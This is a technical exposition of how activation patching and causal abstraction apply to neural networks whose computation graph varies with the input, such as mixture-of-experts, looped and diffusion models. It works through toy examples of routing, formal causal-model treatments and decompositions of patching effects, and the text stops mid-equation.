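# Interventions on neural networks whose computation graph depends on the input

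## Patching activations in networks that choose which computations to run

In activation patching, a researcher runs a trained neural network on one input and records an activation, a value the network computes on the way to its output. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and overwrites the activation at the same place in the computation with the recorded one. If the output changes, that activation had some influence on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates the method with a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If the model answers "Paris" after the researcher copies one component's activation from the France run into the Germany run, that component carried information the model uses for the answer. The France run is the source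 run, the Germany run is the base run, and the copying is an interchange intervention, or "patching" for short.

Researchers developed activation patching on networks that perform the same operations on every input, but many current language models do not. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). If a researcher patches an activation in layer 10 of such a model, the patch can change the input to the router in layer 20 so that it selects expert 7 instead of expert 3. The measured change in the output then combines the effect of the patched value on operations that would have run anyway with the effect of running a different expert.

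Intervening at one layer often changes which experts later layers select. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forced one expert to replace another at two or three layers of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B, and let the other layers select experts as usual. At least one later layer changed its expert set in 91.5% of these interventions on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma 4. They then repeated each intervention with the later expert sets held at their original members. They measured effects on the gap between the model's scores for two answers. On Qwen3.6, the two versions of an intervention differed by 0.058 on average, compared with an average effect of 0.108. On Gemma 4, the figures were 0.123 and 0.401. The percentages may not carry over to patching, which copies an activation from another run instead of swapping experts, but the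 mechanism does, because both methods alter a value that reaches a later router.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

To say what a patch measures, we need to define the model it intervenes on. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a pair $\mathcal{M} = (\Sigma, \{F_X\})$. The signature $\Sigma$ lists a fixed set of variables and the values each can take. The mechanism $F_X$ computes the variable $X$ from the others. For a neural network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the mechanisms are the arithmetic of the layers. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, an input $x$ determines the value of every variable, and we write $A(x)$ for the value of $A$.

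An intervention $A \leftarrow a$ replaces the mechanism of $A$ with the constant $a$ and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In an interchange intervention the constant comes from another run. In the notation of Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, the result is

$$\mathcal{M}(b \mid A \leftarrow A(s)),$$

the output on the base input $b$ when $A$ has the value it took on the source input $s$.

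An algorithm that a person can read is also a causal model, usually one with few variables. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the algorithm correctly predicts what interventions on the network do. It requires an alignment, which assigns a set of activations to each variable of the algorithm and supplies a map $\tau$ from activation values to the algorithm's values. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ abstracts the network $\mathcal{N}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ that the alignment covers,

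$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

A very small network shows how the test works. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use one that computes logical AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and with rounded weights it computes

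$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

The network answers "true" when $o > 0$, which happens only for the input (1, 1), so it is always correct. A natural explanation is that $h_1$ stores the first input, $h_2$ stores the second, and the last step combines them. We can test this by patching $h_1$, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the explanation is right, both stored inputs are now true, so the answer should be "true". But with $h_1$ at its source value of 0.60 and $h_2$ at its base value of 0.94, $o$ is −0.26, so the network answers "false", which contradicts the explanation.

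It fails only there, as it happens. Four bases and four sources make sixteen possible patches of $h_1$, and on the other fifteen the network and the algorithm agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is this share of agreement. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs, with activation $A$ aligned to the algorithm's variable $V$, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(\mathcal{N}(b \mid A \leftarrow A(s))) = \mathcal{H}(\tau(b) \mid V \leftarrow V(\tau(s)))\big],$$

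here 15/16, or about 94%. One can also keep the algorithm and change the alignment. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal the two inputs exactly, and patching those produces agreement on all sixteen pairs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built a search for such rotations, and with it they reached 100% on a trained network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal.

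Averaging patching results over inputs can hide which inputs an explanation fails on, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs into regions where the explanation holds up under patching and regions where it does not.

### The assumption that both runs share a graph

Every run contained an $h_1$ that fed the same sum. All sixteen patches relied on this, though nobody had to check it. In general, an interchange intervention needs the target variable to exist in both the source run, where its value is copied, and the base run, where that value is inserted. The patch also must not change which variables are downstream or how they are connected.

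Published definitions tend to assume, without saying so, that a network has the same components for every input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) numbers a network's components, computes the ones before the target as normal and sets the target to the new value, which presupposes one list of components for all inputs. In *Parasite Features* (2026), the intervention replaces a single value while "leaving everything else untouched". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which account for how any valid input becomes an output. The assumption is nearly harmless for a dense transformer, a language model in which every layer runs in full for every token. Even there, it fails when two prompts differ in length, because the longer one has activations at positions that the shorter one lacks, but researchers can avoid this by pairing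 prompts of equal length.

We can give the AND network two experts for its last step. Expert 1 computes $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, as before, and expert 2 computes $0.5h_1 - 1$. A router runs expert 1 when $h_1 > 0$ and expert 2 otherwise. The network still answers all four inputs correctly. On the base input (0, 1), $h_1$ is −0.34, so expert 2 runs and the output is −1.17. Patching in the source value 0.60 makes the router switch to expert 1, and the output rises by 0.91 to −0.26. If the experimenter forces expert 2 to run as before, the output rises by only 0.47 to −0.70. Later sections call the first case the free route and the second the frozen route. Both results are correct measures of what patching $h_1$ does, and the definition above is ambiguous between them until we decide whether the router is one of the mechanisms that stay in place. Patching the output of expert 1 is a worse problem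 because the base run has no such output to overwrite.

### Four families of network

Mixture-of-experts models are the most common case. In the standard form, which Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write out, a layer with $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$ receives a vector $x$ for a token and computes

$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(s, k), \qquad h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}.$$

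The scores $s$ are the router logits, $S$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and $g_i$ is the gate weight that multiplies the output of expert $i$. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, which allows about 1.4 trillion different sets per token and layer; GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32. The router reads the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer carries from layer to layer, so a patch almost anywhere upstream can change the selection. In models with expert-choice routing, which *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes, each expert instead selects the tokens that score highest for it. A patch at one token can then push another token out of an expert's quota, changing which operations run at that unpatched token.

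Networks with adaptive depth vary how many layers they apply. Some have exit tests at intermediate layers and stop once the prediction's confidence is high enough; others decide at each layer whether to process a token or skip the layer. An easy input may exit after layer 12, while a hard one goes through all 40. The easy run then has no layer 30 activation to replace with one from the hard run. A patch at layer 10 can also change the result of a later exit test, which adds or removes all the layers after that test.

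A looped network applies the same block of layers repeatedly. When a halting rule ends the loop, two runs can differ in length, so the experimenter needs a rule for matching passes of the source run to passes of the base run. Counting from the start gives a different match than counting from the end. The graph can also vary when the number of passes is fixed. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports that in a looped mixture-of-experts model with eight passes, the top-scoring expert for the same token at the same layer changed between adjacent passes 49.4% of the time. *SMELT* (2026) compares models that apply their layers twice and finds that in the sparsest of them, a token reuses only two or three of its eight experts on the second pass.

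Diffusion samplers refine an output over many steps. In image generation, they start from noise, and the network removes a little of it at each step. With a fixed schedule, the computation graph is the same for every input, but some samplers use the current state to choose the size of the next step, so the number of steps varies. Diffusion language models commonly start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several rounds, often beginning with the positions that have the most confident predictions. A patch in the third round can change which positions the model fills in next as well as which words it puts there, and every later round then works from a different partial text.

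### Soft dependence and discrete selection

Dense transformers have a fixed computation graph, but what they compute still depends on the input, and patching them has problems too. For each input, an attention head, the component that moves information between positions, computes how much weight to give each earlier token. Patching an activation can shift those weights substantially. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that replacing the output of one attention layer in a dense 7-billion-parameter model made a later attention layer contribute more, partly making up for the damage. The effect of a patch also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the standard measure of a component's effect contains interaction terms with other components, and they demonstrate the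 resulting errors in GPT-2, an early dense model.

But this dependence is soft. The function that produces attention weights always gives values above zero, so every permitted connection is present in every run and only its strength varies. Every variable is computed, even when a unit outputs zero, so one can record and copy its value.

Discrete selection decides whether an operation runs at all, so an arbitrarily small change in a score can produce a finite change in the output. Under the top-k formula, when the rising score of an unselected expert ties with that of the weakest selected one, the new expert replaces the old one and takes over its gate weight $g$. The layer's output then jumps by $g(E_{\text{new}}(x) - E_{\text{old}}(x))$, which is nonzero unless the two experts agree on $x$. Within a selected set, the gate weights vary smoothly. A patch that changes no selections therefore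 acts on a network that behaves like a fixed one, and the ordinary definitions apply unchanged. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, no later expert set changed in 8.5% of the interventions on Qwen3.6 and 16.5% on Gemma 4.

One can still write the layer as a sum over all $N$ experts, with zero weight on the unselected ones, which gives a fixed list of variables. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this by setting the contribution of an unselected expert to zero. This is a sensible convention for the contribution, but it does not supply the expert's output, which according to Yoon and colleagues "never enters the computation graph". The next section covers formal ways to treat such missing values.

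### The claim of generality

McGrath and colleagues identify the causal graph with the network's computation graph and conclude that the intervention framework covers deterministic feedforward networks in general, where "all that changes is the structure of the graph". This seems right for a move from one fixed architecture to another. The four families are a harder test of this claim because their graph structure changes between inputs to the same network, and sometimes between the base run before the patch and the base run after it. Millière and Buckner require the graph to represent the actual flow of computation faithfully, and a graph drawn from one run may not do that for the next.

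Researchers already treat routing differently when they patch activations. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) copy activations between runs of nine mixture-of-experts models and let each model select its own experts from that point on. Lu and colleagues define an expert's contribution under the selection already observed in each run, and they say that this does not measure what would happen if the model were free to reroute. Both papers describe their method as patching or replacing activations, but their effect sizes are not comparable because only the first includes the effects of rerouting.

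## How to write a changing computation graph as a causal model

An effect measured by patching is an effect in some causal model, and a network with routing allows more than one reasonable model. These models differ on whether an operation that did not run has a value, what that value is, and what happens when a researcher sets it. A researcher can list every possible operation and switch off the unused ones, let the set of variables depend on earlier steps in the run, or treat the network as a program and define interventions on its execution. Most of this theory predates current language models. Its examples concern police work, radar and helpful neighbours, but they carry over to networks with little change.

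### One fixed graph with switches

Take the AND network with two experts from the previous section. Let $e_1 = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ and $e_2 = 0.5h_1 - 1$ be the outputs of the experts, and let $r$ be 1 when $h_1 > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$o = r\,e_1 + (1 - r)\,e_2 .$$

All eight variables now have a value on every input, so the ordinary definitions of intervention and causal abstraction apply. A full mixture-of-experts layer can be written the same way, with one term per expert and a gate weight of zero for each unselected expert. A layer that the network can skip becomes $h + sF(h)$, where $s$ is 0 if the layer is skipped and 1 if it runs. A loop needs a separate copy of its block for every pass, up to a maximum that the modeler must choose.

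Writing the router as a variable $r$ settles the ambiguity about patching $h_1$, because the two possible results come from different interventions in the same model. On the base input (0, 1), setting only $h_1$ to its source value gives the free-route result, and setting $h_1$ to that value while holding $r$ at 0 gives the frozen-route result.

The fixed graph can mislead when we patch an expert that the router did not select. On the source input (1, 1), expert 1 runs and outputs 0.08, which makes the answer "true". If we copy that 0.08 into $e_1$ on the base run, where the router selects expert 2, the output stays at −1.17. It would stay there whatever value we copied, because the model multiplies $e_1$ by zero.

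Expert 1 can still affect the output. Setting $r$ alone to 1 moves the output to −1.20, but setting both $r$ and $e_1$ to their source values moves it to 0.08 and flips the answer. A researcher who patches one variable at a time would record effects of 0 for $e_1$ and −0.03 for $r$, and miss the joint effect of 1.25. Under the definition in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019), $X$ causally influences $Y$ if changing $X$ changes $Y$ in at least one context, where a context is some other intervention that stays in place. Changing $e_1$ changes the output when $r = 1$, so $e_1$ influences the output. A single patch with zero effect rules out an effect only in the context of that run.

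The base run also never computed $e_1$. Software for mixture-of-experts models sends each token only to the selected experts, so a researcher who wants a missing output must feed the layer's input to that expert in a separate call. Doing so for every unselected expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 120 extra evaluations in each of 48 layers, or 5,760 per token, compared with the 384 that the model normally makes. The result is well defined because the layer's input exists, but it may not mean much. Training adjusts an expert mainly on the tokens that the router sends to it, so its output on other tokens may be close to arbitrary. If a run exits after layer 12, its missing activation at layer 30 is even further from anything the run computed, because it depends on layers 13 to 29, which did not run either.

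Choosing the contribution $c_1 = r\,e_1$ as the variable avoids the extra evaluations, much as Lu and colleagues do when they set the contribution of an unselected expert to zero. The unselected expert no longer needs to be computed, but patching its contribution does change the output. Copying 0.08 into $c_1$ on the base run gives 0.08 − 1.17 = −1.09, the sum of both experts' outputs, which the network never produces without intervention. In a top-k layer, such a patch would leave $k + 1$ experts contributing, with gate weights that sum to more than one.

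### Models in which the variables depend on context

A factor graph writes a probability distribution as a product of functions, called factors, each of which involves only a few of the variables. Minka and Winn, in *Gates*, add a container that switches part of such a graph on or off. The container, a gate, has a selector variable $c$ and a key, and it is on when $c$ equals the key. Around factors $f_i$, it produces the term

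$$\Big(\prod_i f_i(x)\Big)^{\delta(c = \text{key})},$$

where the exponent is 1 if the gate is on and 0 if it is off. Anything to the power zero is 1, so the factors in an off gate constrain nothing.

In the AND network, the router's choice $r$ is the selector, and each expert's equation goes in its own gate. When expert 1's gate is off, the value of $e_1$ depends on whether we draw $e_1$ inside or outside the gate. A variable inside the gate takes a default value of false or zero. In one of Minka and Winn's examples, a gate contains the contribution of a genetic variant to a trait such as height. When the gate is off, the contribution is 0 and a background model alone explains the trait. If $e_1$ is outside the gate and only its equation is inside, nothing constrains $e_1$ and all values are equally likely. Neither convention gives −1.20, the value that expert 1 would have computed.

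*Causality with Gates* (Winn, 2012) represents interventions with the same device. A variable $Z$ gets two gates and a switch called doZ. When doZ is false, $Z$ depends on its usual causes. When doZ is true, the gate around those causes turns off, and another gate connects $Z$ to a factor $I(Z)$ that describes the intervention. If $I$ puts all probability on one value, the intervention sets $Z$ to that value. For an interchange intervention, that value would come from the source run. $I$ can also be a distribution, such as a coin flip. Winn derives all three rules of the do-calculus from this construction. Judea Pearl's theory of causation uses these rules to turn questions about interventions into questions about observed data.

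Gates are useful here because routing and patching can both be written as switching them. Winn also lets one switch control several pairs of gates to represent "fat hand" interventions, such as a drug that blocks other receptors besides its target. A patch that holds every later router at its original choice has the same structure, except that the researcher intends the extra interventions. The derivation of the three rules assumes that gates contain only factors, not variables, though, so it does not cover a graph in which an expert's output exists only when the expert runs.

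*The Causal Manipulation of Chain Event Graphs* (Riccomagno and Smith, 2007) begins with an example in which some variables exist only under certain outcomes. Police hold a man who they believe threw a brick through a window and stole money. If they bring him to court, it matters whether the forensic service finds matching glass on his clothes and whether a witness identifies him. If they have to release him, nobody collects the glass or hears the witness, and "these variables do not exist under this contingency".

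An event tree represents this directly. Each non-leaf node is a situation, the edges leaving it are the events that can come next, with their probabilities, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete history. Only the histories that go to court contain nodes for the glass and the witness. A chain event graph compresses the tree by merging situations whose entire futures have the same structure and probabilities into one vertex, called a position, and by ending all paths at a single vertex. Undirected edges join positions that have the same distribution over the next event but different futures after it.

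An intervention on such a graph replaces the distribution over what happens next in each chosen situation and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. It can depend on earlier events, as in making the witness identify the suspect only if the glass matches. Similarly, a researcher could patch a network only in runs that reach expert 7.

Riccomagno and Smith also study interventions that force every history through a given position $w$. For a quantity $Y$ that exists only after $w$, they assign the value 0 to all histories that miss $w$, having first made sure that 0 is not one of its real values. This zero is a label for "not reached", while the zero inside an off gate is a number that enters later calculations. They then prove that

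$$\hat{P}(Y = y) = P(Y = y \mid w),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probability after the intervention. Forcing all histories through $w$ gives the same distribution of $Y$ as looking only at the histories that reach $w$ unforced.

This does not generally hold for experts, so we can't learn the effect of forcing tokens into expert 7 by observing the tokens that already go there. A position summarizes everything that matters for the future, but expert 7's output depends on the token, and the router sends it a particular selection of tokens. Riccomagno and Smith give a similar warning about the suspect. The model can predict the effect of forcing a trial if whether cases normally reach court depends on a judge being available, but it would almost certainly fail if someone drops cases because they judge the evidence too weak to convince a jury. A router resembles the second arrangement because it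 selects tokens by their content.

*Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) gives procedures for computing interventions on probability trees. Each node holds an identifier, a list of statements that become true there, such as "X = 0", and a list of transitions to other nodes with their probabilities. The direction of causation can differ between branches. In the paper's running example, $Y$ influences $Z$ when $X = 0$, but $Z$ influences $Y$ when $X = 1$. Something similar happens in a diffusion language model that fills position 5 before position 9 in one run and after it in another.

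To make an event true, the algorithm finds the first node on each path where the event is determined to be true or false. It removes the transitions into the nodes where the event is false and rescales the other transitions out of the same parent nodes. No other transition changes. Every variable must receive exactly one value on every path, or the algorithm stops with an error, so a tree for the AND network must record something like "$e_1$ = none" on the branch where expert 2 runs.

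Patching can therefore change which expert runs. Suppose that the tree includes 0.08 among the possible outputs of expert 1, and that a researcher intervenes to make $e_1 = 0.08$ on the base input (0, 1). This can't happen on the expert 2 branch, so the algorithm removes the router's transition into that branch. The run goes through expert 1 instead, and the final output is 0.08. In the fixed graph, the same intervention left the output at −1.17. The results differ because the intervention on the tree makes the event "expert 1 outputs 0.08" occur, which requires expert 1 to run.

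The result also depends on whether selection comes before or after intervention. In the example by Genewein and colleagues, setting $Y$ to 1 and then learning that $Z = 0$ gives $X = 0$ a probability of 5/8, while the reverse order gives 3/5. Researchers who discard the runs in which a patch changed the route are selecting after they intervene, so they may estimate a different effect from those who select first by choosing input pairs with matching routes.

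### Programs as causal models

Loops of unknown length fit poorly into finite graphs and trees, but a short program can describe them. *From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard 2025, first presented in 2017) explores building causal models out of programs. The programs are Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape, and the cells of the tape are the variables. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard 2018) adopts Icard's definition of an intervention, in which the chosen values are written into their cells and the program then runs with any writes to those cells ignored.

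If an operation does not run, its value is whatever its cell held at the start. We can write the AND network as a program that computes $e_1$ and copies it to the output if $h_1 > 0$, and otherwise does the same with $e_2$. Holding $e_1$ at 0.08 on the base input then leaves the output at −1.17, as in the fixed graph, but does not require evaluating expert 1.

Programs can violate a rule that causal models normally obey. Write $[\alpha]\beta$ for "if $\alpha$ were held true, $\beta$ would be true when the program ends". The rule, called composition or cautious monotonicity, is

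$$([\alpha]\beta \wedge [\alpha]\gamma) \rightarrow [\alpha \wedge \beta]\gamma .$$

If holding $\alpha$ would make both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ true, then holding $\beta$ as well makes no difference to $\gamma$. In patching, this means that overwriting an activation with the value it already has does not change the output. Researchers rely on this whenever they check their code by patching a run's activations back into the same run.

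Ibeling and Icard illustrate the failure with three neighbours. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would each want to help, but only if the other wasn't already helping. When they hear of the trouble, each checks whether the other is on the way, sees nobody, and sets out without checking again. So if Alf were in trouble, both would go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were set to be helping from the start, Cam would see her and stay home, even though Bea goes in both cases.

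The same failure occurs in a loop, which is closer to a network. Let $x$ and $y$ start at 0, and while $x$ is below 3, add 1 to both. Normally both end at 3. By composition, holding $x$ at 3 should leave $y$ at 3, since $x$ ends at 3 anyway. But if we hold $x$ at 3 throughout, the loop never runs and $y$ stays at 0.

This can easily happen by accident. Patching software usually attaches a patch to a layer, and in a looped network the same layer runs on every pass. Unless the researcher specifies a pass, the patch overwrites the activation on all of them.

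Holding $x$ at 0 instead makes the loop run forever while $y$ grows, because the intervention blocks every increase in $x$. By the 2018 definition, $[\alpha]\beta$ is true of any deterministic program that never halts under $\alpha$, so "$y$ would end at 5" and "$y$ would not end at 5" are both true. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a program under an intervention halts with a given result. Real networks usually limit the number of passes, which guarantees an answer but makes it depend on the limit. For example, $y$ ends at 8 with a limit of 8 passes and at 100 with a limit of 100.

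### Indexing the variables by time

The failure of composition disappears if $x$ and $y$ become separate variables at each pass:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + 1 & \text{if } x_t < 3 \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad y_{t+1} = \begin{cases} y_t + 1 & \text{if } x_t < 3 \\ y_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a normal run $x_3 = 3$ and $y_3 = 3$, and setting $x_3$ to 3 changes nothing, as composition requires. Holding $x$ at 3 throughout is now a different intervention, because it also sets $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 3, which changes their values. The time indices also let us state interventions that the original program could not distinguish. Setting only $x_1$ to 3 ends the loop early with $y$ at 1, and setting only $x_1$ to 0 adds a pass, so $y$ ends at 4.

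Ibeling and Icard accept that time indices block the example with Alf, but they think always requiring them is too strict, since we may not know the order of events inside a program. For example, someone who uses an image generator as a black box can request a city with a blue sky without knowing when the program decides on clouds. This objection seems weak for activation patching, where the experimenter can observe every pass. However, time indices don't determine which pass of a source run corresponds to which pass of a base run. A later section discusses this problem, called step alignment.

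They do not solve the halting problem either. If we hold every $x_t$ at 0, the equations give $y_t = t$ for all $t$, so each variable has a value but there is no final $y$.

In their 2019 paper, Ibeling and Icard work out when programs and structural equations are equivalent. A system of structural equations has one equation per variable, here a computable one in which only earlier variables appear. The program must satisfy these conditions:

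- It writes each variable at most once and never erases it.
- Some computable assignment of times to variables exists under which a variable influences only later ones.
- Holding variables at the values they would take anyway changes no others, even while other interventions are in place.
- Under every computable intervention, each variable eventually receives a value.

The condition about holding variables at their own values rules out some odd programs, such as one that tries to flip a cell, reads it back, and branches on whether the flip succeeded. Holding the cell at any value, including its own, changes how such a program behaves.

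Every program that meets the conditions has a matching system of equations, every such system has a matching program, and the two give the same results under all computable interventions. We turn equations into a program by computing the variables one by one, working out earlier ones whenever an equation depends on them. We find the equation for a variable $X$ from a program by running the program with all other variables held at given values and reading off what it writes to $X$. Composition again holds for everything in this class.

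Feedforward networks belong to this class, according to Ibeling and Icard. A mixture-of-experts model with a fixed number of layers should too, as long as its variables are indexed by layer, token and expert, and unselected experts receive some value. A natural choice is "undefined", which the paper uses in a radar problem with an unknown number of aircraft. The infinite list of variables in that problem includes one for the position of the 77th aircraft, which is "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. The activation on pass 30 of a loop that stopped after pass 12 could be undefined in the same sense. This value is easy to record but hard to copy into a longer run, because the next layer's arithmetic has no result for "undefined" and the researcher has to invent a rule. A network with no limit on its passes fails the last condition if its variables include the final output, since an intervention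 may prevent the network from ever producing that output.

To handle random programs, *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) puts the results of all coin flips on a separate tape, fixes that tape, and then intervenes as before. The probability of a claim is the probability of drawing a tape on which it holds. For a diffusion sampler, fixing the tape means using the same noise with and without the patch. Programs also need to halt only with probability 1, rather than on every tape. A program that flips coins until the first 1 meets this requirement, even though it never halts on a tape of all zeros.

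### When two inputs use different experts

Missing values also cause trouble in studies that only compare activations. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compares the internal states of language models on pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." In many dense models, a feedforward layer computes $W(a \odot u)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $a$ is called the gate and controls how much of each entry of the value vector $u$ passes through; it is unrelated to the gates of Minka and Winn. With subscript 1 for the true sentence and 2 for the false one, the difference splits exactly into two terms:

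$$a_1 \odot u_1 - a_2 \odot u_2 = \Delta a \odot \bar{u} + \bar{a} \odot \Delta u,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference within the pair and a bar is the mean. One term comes from the change in the gate and the other from the change in the values. In the dense models, Vicidomini used this split to ask which of the two vectors makes feedforward layers write against the direction that separates true from false sentences, and the evidence pointed mainly to the values.

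In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert has its own $a$ and $u$. If the router sends the two sentences to different experts, $\Delta a$ subtracts one expert's gate entries from another's, even though entry 5 of one expert has nothing to do with entry 5 of the other. The subtraction usually runs without an error because experts in a layer tend to have the same size. Vicidomini concludes that the split has no layer-level counterpart and does not construct a substitute for the two mixture-of-experts models in the study.

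The fixed graph does permit a substitute. With gate weights $g_e$ equal to zero for unselected experts, the difference between the layer's two outputs is

$$\sum_e \big(\bar{g}_e\, \Delta E_e + \Delta g_e\, \bar{E}_e\big).$$

The $\Delta E_e$ part compares each expert with itself, so it divides further into gate and value terms. The $\Delta g_e$ part captures the change in routing. But if only one of the sentences reached an expert, both parts contain that expert's output on the other sentence, which the model never computed. That output cancels when we add the parts together, but the split between routing and computation would still depend on it.

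Routing paired sentences to different experts may also have disturbed the comparison of whole layers. At the point where the true and false sentences were easiest to separate, the feedforward layers of seven dense models had standardized effects between −0.41 and −1.43 along the truth direction. In the two mixture-of-experts models, from the Granite family, the effects were +0.47 and −0.58, while attention, which involves no router, behaved about as it did in the dense models. Vicidomini suggests that a pair routed to different experts mixes two functions. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because Vicidomini did not measure how often the sentences in a pair shared experts, and only one of the two models falls outside the dense range.

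### What the treatments can express and what they cost

The table compares the treatments on the AND network with base input (0, 1), where expert 2 runs and the unpatched output is −1.17.

| Treatment | Value of expert 1's output | Final output after setting it to 0.08 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | −1.20, from an extra evaluation | −1.17 | Evaluating unused operations; a maximum length for loops |
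| Gates | 0 inside the gate, unconstrained outside it | −1.17, with the variable outside | No proof of the do-calculus rules for variables inside gates |
| Chain event graphs and probability trees | Absent, or recorded as "none" | 0.08 | A path for every possible history |
| Programs | Initial content of its cell, or "undefined" | −1.17 | Interventions can violate composition or prevent halting |

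Trees are the most expressive way to represent which operations exist and in what order they happen, but they grow very quickly. A single token could take about $10^{583}$ different routes through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The algorithms of Genewein and colleagues visit a tree's nodes one by one and do not exploit independence between variables, so they could not handle a tree of that size. Activations also vary continuously, so a tree that included them would have uncountably many nodes and need different techniques.

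Although chain event graphs merge equivalent situations, Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, point out that they still depend on the number of possible histories and that it can be hard to read causes from them even with very few variables. They define a restricted class of trees, each equivalent to a collection of ordinary causal graphs for different contexts. For the AND network, one could draw a graph for runs that use expert 1 and another for runs that use expert 2, which is much easier to read. But all the graphs use the same fixed list of variables, so the output of an expert that did not run still needs a placeholder.

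The fixed graph with the router as an explicit variable seems the best default for a mixture-of-experts layer, because the number of operations is known in advance and a researcher needs to evaluate an unselected expert only when the experiment uses its output. A network with a halting rule is easier to describe as a program with time-indexed variables and a stated maximum number of passes. Trees are more practical for the short, readable algorithms that researchers propose as explanations of a network, which may need only a few branches.

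## Whether the route should respond to the patch

Once the causal model includes the router as a variable, a researcher who patches an activation can recompute the route, keep the route from the base run, or use the route from the source run. These options can produce very different results, even in a very small layer.

Suppose a layer receives two activations, $a$ and $b$. Expert A returns $a + b$ and expert B returns $3a - b$. The router picks A when $a + b$ is below 4 and B otherwise. The base run has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the source run has $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, so the layer uses A and returns 3 in both runs. If we patch $a = 3$ from the source run into the base run, the sum rises to 5, so the router picks B, which neither run used, and the layer returns 7. If we make the layer use A, as it did before the patch, it returns 5.

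### Three effects of one patch

Let $Y(v, r)$ be the output on the base input when the patched activation has the value $v$ and the network follows route $r$. Let $R(v)$ be the route that the network chooses on the base input when that activation has the value $v$. We write $v_0$ for the base value, $v_1$ for the source value, $r_0 = R(v_0)$ for the base route and $r_s$ for the route of the source run. Then

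$$\begin{aligned}
\text{free-route effect} &= Y(v_1, R(v_1)) - Y(v_0, r_0) \\
\text{frozen-route effect} &= Y(v_1, r_0) - Y(v_0, r_0) \\
\text{transplanted-route effect} &= Y(v_1, r_s) - Y(v_0, r_0).
\end{aligned}$$

In the example, these are 4, 2 and 2.

The free-route effect is the change in output when the activation takes its source value and the rest of the network responds as usual. The frozen-route effect is the change in output when the activation takes its source value but the network uses the same operations as in the base run. The transplanted-route effect is the combined effect, on the base input, of the source value and the source run's choice of operations.

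The frozen and transplanted effects agree here only because both runs used A. A different source run, with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, uses B. Copying its $a$ changes nothing, so the free and frozen effects are both 0. Transplanting its route forces B on the base input and gives $3 - 2 = 1$, an effect of −2. The source route depends on everything in the source run, including the value of $b$, which we didn't copy.

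Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a score for how much part of an input contributed to an output is ambiguous until the researcher says what the calculation holds fixed. Researchers who report patching effects also need to say what they held fixed.

### Direct, indirect and interaction effects

To break down the free-route effect of 4, we need the output for every combination of value and expert, with $b = 2$ throughout:

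| | Expert A runs | Expert B runs |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 3 | 1 |
| $a = 3$ | 5 | 7 |

Changing only the value moves the output from 3 to 5, an effect of 2. Changing only the route moves it from 3 to 1, an effect of −2. If these simply added, the patch would do nothing. The remaining 4 is an interaction: B multiplies $a$ by 3, so the new value matters more when B runs. With $r_1 = R(v_1)$, the full breakdown is

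$$\begin{aligned}
\underbrace{Y(v_1, r_1) - Y(v_0, r_0)}_{4} ={}& \underbrace{Y(v_1, r_0) - Y(v_0, r_0)}_{2} + \underbrace{Y(v_0, r_1) - Y(v_0, r_0)}_{-2} \\
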